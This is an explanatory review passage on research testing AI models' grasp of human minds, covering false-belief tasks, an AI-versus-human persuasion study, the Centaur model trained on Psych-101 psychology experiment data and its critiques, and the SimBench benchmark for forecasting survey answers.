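Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each by dragging characters and objects around a picture. Their success rate on false beliefs fell between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and only GPT-5 did significantly better than they did. People had the advantage of a more natural interface, but the researchers had screened them only for fluent English, a high completion rate on earlier online studies and success at two simple tasks. People's success also varied less from setting to setting than that of the stronger models, which suggests that the models relied more on the wording.

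Three of the models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe, but GPT-5 doesn't. So the gap isn't a fixed property of language models, at least in a world this simple, where characters always go where the model sends them and never wonder why. Many of the false beliefs can also be produced by a single sequence (show a character something, send the character away, then change it), which a model could learn without reasoning about minds.

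### Persuading real people

Real people can refuse, argue back or lose interest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 British listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell listeners which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

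The human opponents became progressively harder to beat. The strongest online workers came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

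| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead is measured only against the AI models in the coaching experiment. No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

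The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

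When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The setting also favored the AI, because the human persuaders couldn't use their faces and voices as canvassers normally do, and none of the listeners knew their persuader as they would know a friend or a doctor.

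### Persuasion without a model of the listener

To show that a persuader uses a model of the listener, researchers would have to show that it persuades better because it adapts to each listener. Successful persuasion is not enough evidence, since a leaflet can persuade thousands of people without modelling any of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test personalisation directly. They prompted the AI to provide information, not to study its listener. The nearest evidence comes from the human persuaders, who reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with another approach.

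The evidence that quantity matters is much stronger. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones.

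Making more claims can help even a persuader who knows nothing about the listener. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to a particular person. The chance that at least one does is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37. A persuader who understands the listener well enough to raise the chance to 10% per claim, but makes only 12 claims, reaches 72%, which is less than the uninformed persuader reaches with 37. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this explanation but can't distinguish it from others, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

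The number of claims may not fully explain persuasiveness. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made about five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or had some other advantage. When the comparison included the slowed AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, but that difference could be due to chance.

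Lack of effort doesn't explain the human losses well. The debaters had money at stake and weeks to prepare, and the researchers found no sign that people tired over successive conversations. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more claims, but their 1-point gain could be due to chance. More effort also wouldn't enable a person to type 294 words in a second.

Listeners' approval, like votes on chatbot answers, is also weak evidence that a system has understood them correctly. People felt less understood by the slowed AI than by the fast one, although both were the same model and equally able to understand them.

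In a better test, the AI would write its arguments for one listener, and the researchers would show them to another who had started with the same opinion. If the arguments persuaded the second listener just as well, the AI's knowledge of the first had made no difference. To add a literal test to this functional one, the researchers could also ask the AI to predict how far each listener's rating would move and which objection they would give up last.

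### Simulated and human partners

The choice of partner largely determines which of these questions a test can answer.

| Partner | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Almost nothing | The tester can calculate the best reply | Low, since it has no beliefs |
| Another language model | Computing time | The tester decides what it knows, but not what it does | Higher, but it may share the tested model's habits |
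| Person | Pay for every conversation | The tester can only ask what the person believes | Highest, within the setting of the test |

Listeners in the persuasion trials earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. A thousand conversations would cost about £2,800, plus recruitment fees and the pay of any human persuaders. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. Rocca and colleagues' 1,260 games needed no human players. Researchers can rerun simulated games whenever a new model appears, which matters because none of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026.

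A model paired with itself can succeed without taking its partner into account. For example, two copies that both choose the first word in alphabetical order will agree every time. Rocca and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only matches on the expected word, and they also plan to pair different models. A person with unusual associations would be an even harder partner.

Two conversations with the same person are never identical, because the first changes what they think, so researchers who test models with human partners need large groups to separate a real effect from chance. It makes sense to find a model's errors first with programs and simulated partners, where the tester knows the right answer, and then check with people whether the same errors matter. Testing whether a model can predict choices that people have already made in experiments costs less, but then nobody responds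 to what the model does.

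## Centaur: predicting what people do in psychology experiments

Psychologists have recorded millions of choices that people made in experiments, and these records provide another way to test how well a system models the human mind. The tester gives the system the record of one person's session up to a certain choice and asks how probable each option is. The system scores well if it gives a high probability to the option the person took. Unlike in a false-belief story, where the author decides which answer is right, the right answer here is whatever the person did, even if it was careless or foolish.

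### Scoring a probability

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which for a single choice is

cost = −ln(probability given to the option the person took)

The tester averages this penalty over all choices, and a lower average is better. If the system gave the chosen option a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22, and if the probability was 0.5, it is about 0.69. A system that made these two predictions for a person's first and second choices would average 0.46. The penalty is zero if the system was certain of the option the person chose. It is 4.61 if the system gave that option a probability of only 0.01, so confident wrong predictions raise the average a lot.

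Even a perfect model of a person can't reach zero if the person's behaviour is partly random. Suppose someone faces the same choice many times and picks option A 80% of the time, with no pattern.

| Probability the system gives to A | Average cost per choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

If someone takes A 80% of the time, the best forecast is 80% every time, and its average loss is still 0.50. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. It differs between experiments, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the people were. For someone who takes A 99% of the time, the best possible loss is about 0.06, and 0.50 would be a poor result.

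### Psych-101 and Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Psych-101, a collection of records from psychology experiments, and Centaur, a model trained on it. Psych-101 covers 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text, with a participant's whole session in one document. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In many, people choose repeatedly between imaginary slot machines whose payouts they have to discover.

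Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on Psych-101. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Training took about five days and was based only on errors in predicting participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 models from psychology and statistics, most of them made for one kind of experiment. They also tested it on experiments that aren't in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per choice (lower is better).

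| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's log loss of 0.44 is what a system would get if it always gave a 64% probability to the option the person chose. The equivalent probability is 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments those models covered.

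The new cover story is for the two-step task, in which people first choose a vehicle that usually goes to a particular place and then look for treasure there. The test replaced the spaceships used in Psych-101 with magic carpets. The result suggests that Centaur didn't depend on the wording of the original story.

The other two results are less impressive than they look. With three options, a system that gives each the same probability scores 1.10, so the psychologists' model, at 0.98, was hardly better than guessing. Binz and colleagues had set its parameters using a task with two options, whereas Psych-101 also includes tasks with more than three, so a third option was not a big change for Centaur. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which usually offers five answers. If every response was a choice among five, equal probabilities would score 1.61, slightly better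 than Centaur's 1.65, and Centaur would have beaten Llama without predicting the answers well.

In six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur also did better than Llama, though in one of them the difference could be due to chance.

### What earlier choices reveal

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's choices that don't depend on the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left button three times in a row will often press it again. They found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when its input didn't describe any task, and that it did poorly in other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

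Patterns of this kind can improve predictions a lot. Suppose a person presses left half the time overall but repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows only the overall share has an average log loss of 0.69 per choice. A program that always assigns 90% probability to a repeat lowers this to about 0.33, without any information about what the buttons do.

Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports the criticism. They estimated the noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Centaur scored substantially above the ceiling, which should be impossible. It could do so because the usual estimate ignores the order of a person's choices, which Centaur uses. When the researchers had Centaur predict each choice separately, without the record of earlier ones, it reached only about half of the estimated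 ceiling and did no better than the psychologists' models. Its lead in those two experiments therefore came from that record.

Using that record is legitimate, because people have habits and their earlier choices may also reveal something more interesting, such as a dislike of risk. But the psychologists' models had less chance to use it. Centaur could adjust to each person as it read the session, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted the psychologists' models with one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers typically fit these models to each participant separately, so the procedure puts the models at a disadvantage.

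In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed different parts of Centaur's input in the four tasks where it had predicted people best.

| What Centaur received | Compared with the psychologists' models |
|---|---|
| Instructions and full record | Better in all four tasks |
| Full record without instructions | Better in all four |
| Full record with an instruction to always answer "J" | Better in all four |
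| Only the participant's earlier choices | Better in two of four |

Centaur did best with its original input, so it does use the context. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues rather than truly understanding the instructions.

The last row is their best evidence, because a list of button presses contains no information about the task. The second row is weaker evidence, because the record reveals much of the task even without the instructions. In one experiment, where people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, the record still describes each tree, which button the person pressed, and how many points they got or would have got. A human reader could work out the task from that.

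The "J" test is harder to interpret. Centaur is meant to predict a particular person's choices, and the record shows that person pressing other buttons too. A good forecaster would conclude that the person is not following the instruction, and would therefore ignore the instruction. To distinguish predicting choices from following instructions, the testers would need records of people who had received the strange instruction.

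### Running without a person's record

In all these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice. To simulate a participant, it would have to generate the whole session, with its own earlier choices in place of the person's. Namazova and colleagues show how different the two tests can be.

Suppose the left of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the right one does. A person notices the change after a few rounds, so they play the left machine for the first 53 rounds and the right one for the last 47. A program that always assigns a 95% probability to the person repeating their last choice is badly wrong only once in the 99 choices after the first, and its average loss is low, at 0.08. If the same program plays by itself, it switches machines at random about once every 20 rounds, regardless of the rewards.

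When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game 32 times, it adapted only weakly to the change. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama switched more convincingly, although it had been worse at predicting single choices. The choices to predict came from a simple learning program, not from people, so this comparison shows that Centaur can fail to adapt but not exactly how far it is from human behavior.

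Centaur was also tested on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. The player must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour, and find the new rule when it changes. Centaur both kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

Binz and colleagues had gotten better results in their own simulations. One used the horizon task, in which people have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. With six, it makes sense to try the less familiar machine early, because people can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people 52.8, and it explored unfamiliar machines about as much as people did. But when Namazova and colleagues simulated the same task, Centaur's choices didn't depend on the number of rounds or improve over the six rounds the way people's do.

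The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. If people choose the better machine 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in successive rounds, a simulator that chooses it 70% of the time in every round matches their average without learning anything. Researchers who use a simulator to plan an experiment on learning need it to match how people's choices change over time, as well as the average.

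In another simulation by Binz and colleagues, one closer to theory of mind, Centaur predicted how other players would act in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other players were people and 35% when they were artificial agents with similar overall statistics. The human participants in the original study had shown the same difference. Centaur therefore seems to have learned what people tend to do, rather than how to work out any opponent's strategy.

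### From prediction to explanation

As with false-belief stories, accurate predictions don't show that Centaur reaches them the way people reach their choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task instead of training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had also found, using brain scans of people doing the task, that Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues note that models without the special training can reach high levels of agreement with brain scans too.

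The preprint *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that always behaved like a person wouldn't explain why people behave as they do. It adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Centaur's critics still praise Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing models.

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and give an example of how the model can help. In the example experiment, people pick one of two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. A language model given the data generated the explanation that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on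 the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better.

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that combines the two considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The formula explains choices that Centaur had only shown to be predictable.

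Some of Centaur's creators have since responded to the criticism of its simulations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that the simulator is imperfect but argue that it can still lead to theories that hold for people. In their system, language-model agents design an experiment to separate two rival theories, Centaur simulates the participants, and the agents rewrite whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the surviving theories on ten experiments with human participants. As before, the task was to choose between two products, but the ratings used a finer scale.

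| Theory | Mean squared error on human choices |
|---|---|
| Choose the product that wins on more ratings | 0.161 |
| Go by the most reliable rating that differs | 0.110 |
| The two theories found with Centaur | 0.021 and 0.034 |
| Two theories found with human participants | 0.018 and 0.018 |

An error of 0.110 means that predictions typically missed the share of people choosing a product by about 33 percentage points, and an error of 0.021 means they missed by about 14. The theories found with people had an advantage because the same system had derived them from these ten experiments, so the small gap is a good result for Centaur.

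This reply is limited, however. The search started with the first two theories in the table, which are very simple. The participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so the problems that Namazova and colleagues found couldn't arise. Jagadish and colleagues give both facts as likely reasons for their success. They recommend switching to human participants when an experiment is far from Centaur's training data or the rival theories make similar predictions. A second search with a much cruder simulator would show how much of the improvement came from Centaur and how much from the agents that wrote the theories.

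None of this tests whether Centaur can infer what someone believes, as the Sally-Anne test does by asking where Sally will look for her marble. Psych-101 contains little social psychology so far, and a model can predict choices between slot machines very well without representing anyone's beliefs about anyone else.

### Forecasting how groups answer

Researchers also use general-purpose language models to predict what share of a population will give each answer to a question. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people from an American election survey, and its answers closely matched the political attitudes of different groups. Later results were mixed, and they are hard to compare because each study used its own questions and score.

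Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets into one benchmark, with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, gambles and even how funny people find certain jokes. The basic score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. For example, suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. Predicting an even split gives an error of 30 points. A model that predicts 62% would divert it has an error of 18 points, which is 40% smaller, so it scores 40. A model that predicts 10% has an error of 70 points and scores −133. In practice, the researchers divide by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset, because dividing by the error on each question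 would mean dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better within each family, so newer ones may well score higher. Extra reasoning hardly helped, perhaps because people often answer such questions quickly and by rule of thumb.

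Models were best at forecasting stated opinions and worse at forecasting choices, such as which gamble people would take. They did very badly on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and humour, often worse than if they had predicted an even split between the answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable and truthful makes it harder for them to imitate people who aren't.

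Centaur scored only 8.5, while the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model scored 16.6. Both beat the base Llama model, but training on laboratory experiments evidently carries over only partly to surveys.

Forecasts got worse when the models had to predict a particular group instead of the whole population.

| Groups defined by | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
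| Political views | −5.0 |
| Religion | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the losses are probably smaller on most others. They also tested only one characteristic at a time, because too few people in the surveys share any particular combination, such as being young, rural and very religious.

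Another problem is that models' answers vary too little. Companies train chatbots to give the best answer, and Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the models did worse after the training than before. Centaur kept more of the original model's variety, which helped it on divisive questions.

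Noise limits these forecasts too, because a survey only samples the population. If 60% of a population holds an opinion, two surveys of 100 people each will differ by 5 or 6 points on average, so no forecast could reliably match either one exactly. SimBench reduces this problem by using surveys with many participants. It can't completely rule out contamination, so forecasting experimental results that nobody has published yet would be a safer test.

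Surveying more real people makes an estimate more precise, but simulating more people doesn't improve accuracy in the same way. Suppose 55% of people support a policy and a model answers "support" for 90% of the people it imitates. With 1,000 simulated people, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points around 90%. Simulating a million would shrink that margin but leave the estimate at about 90%.
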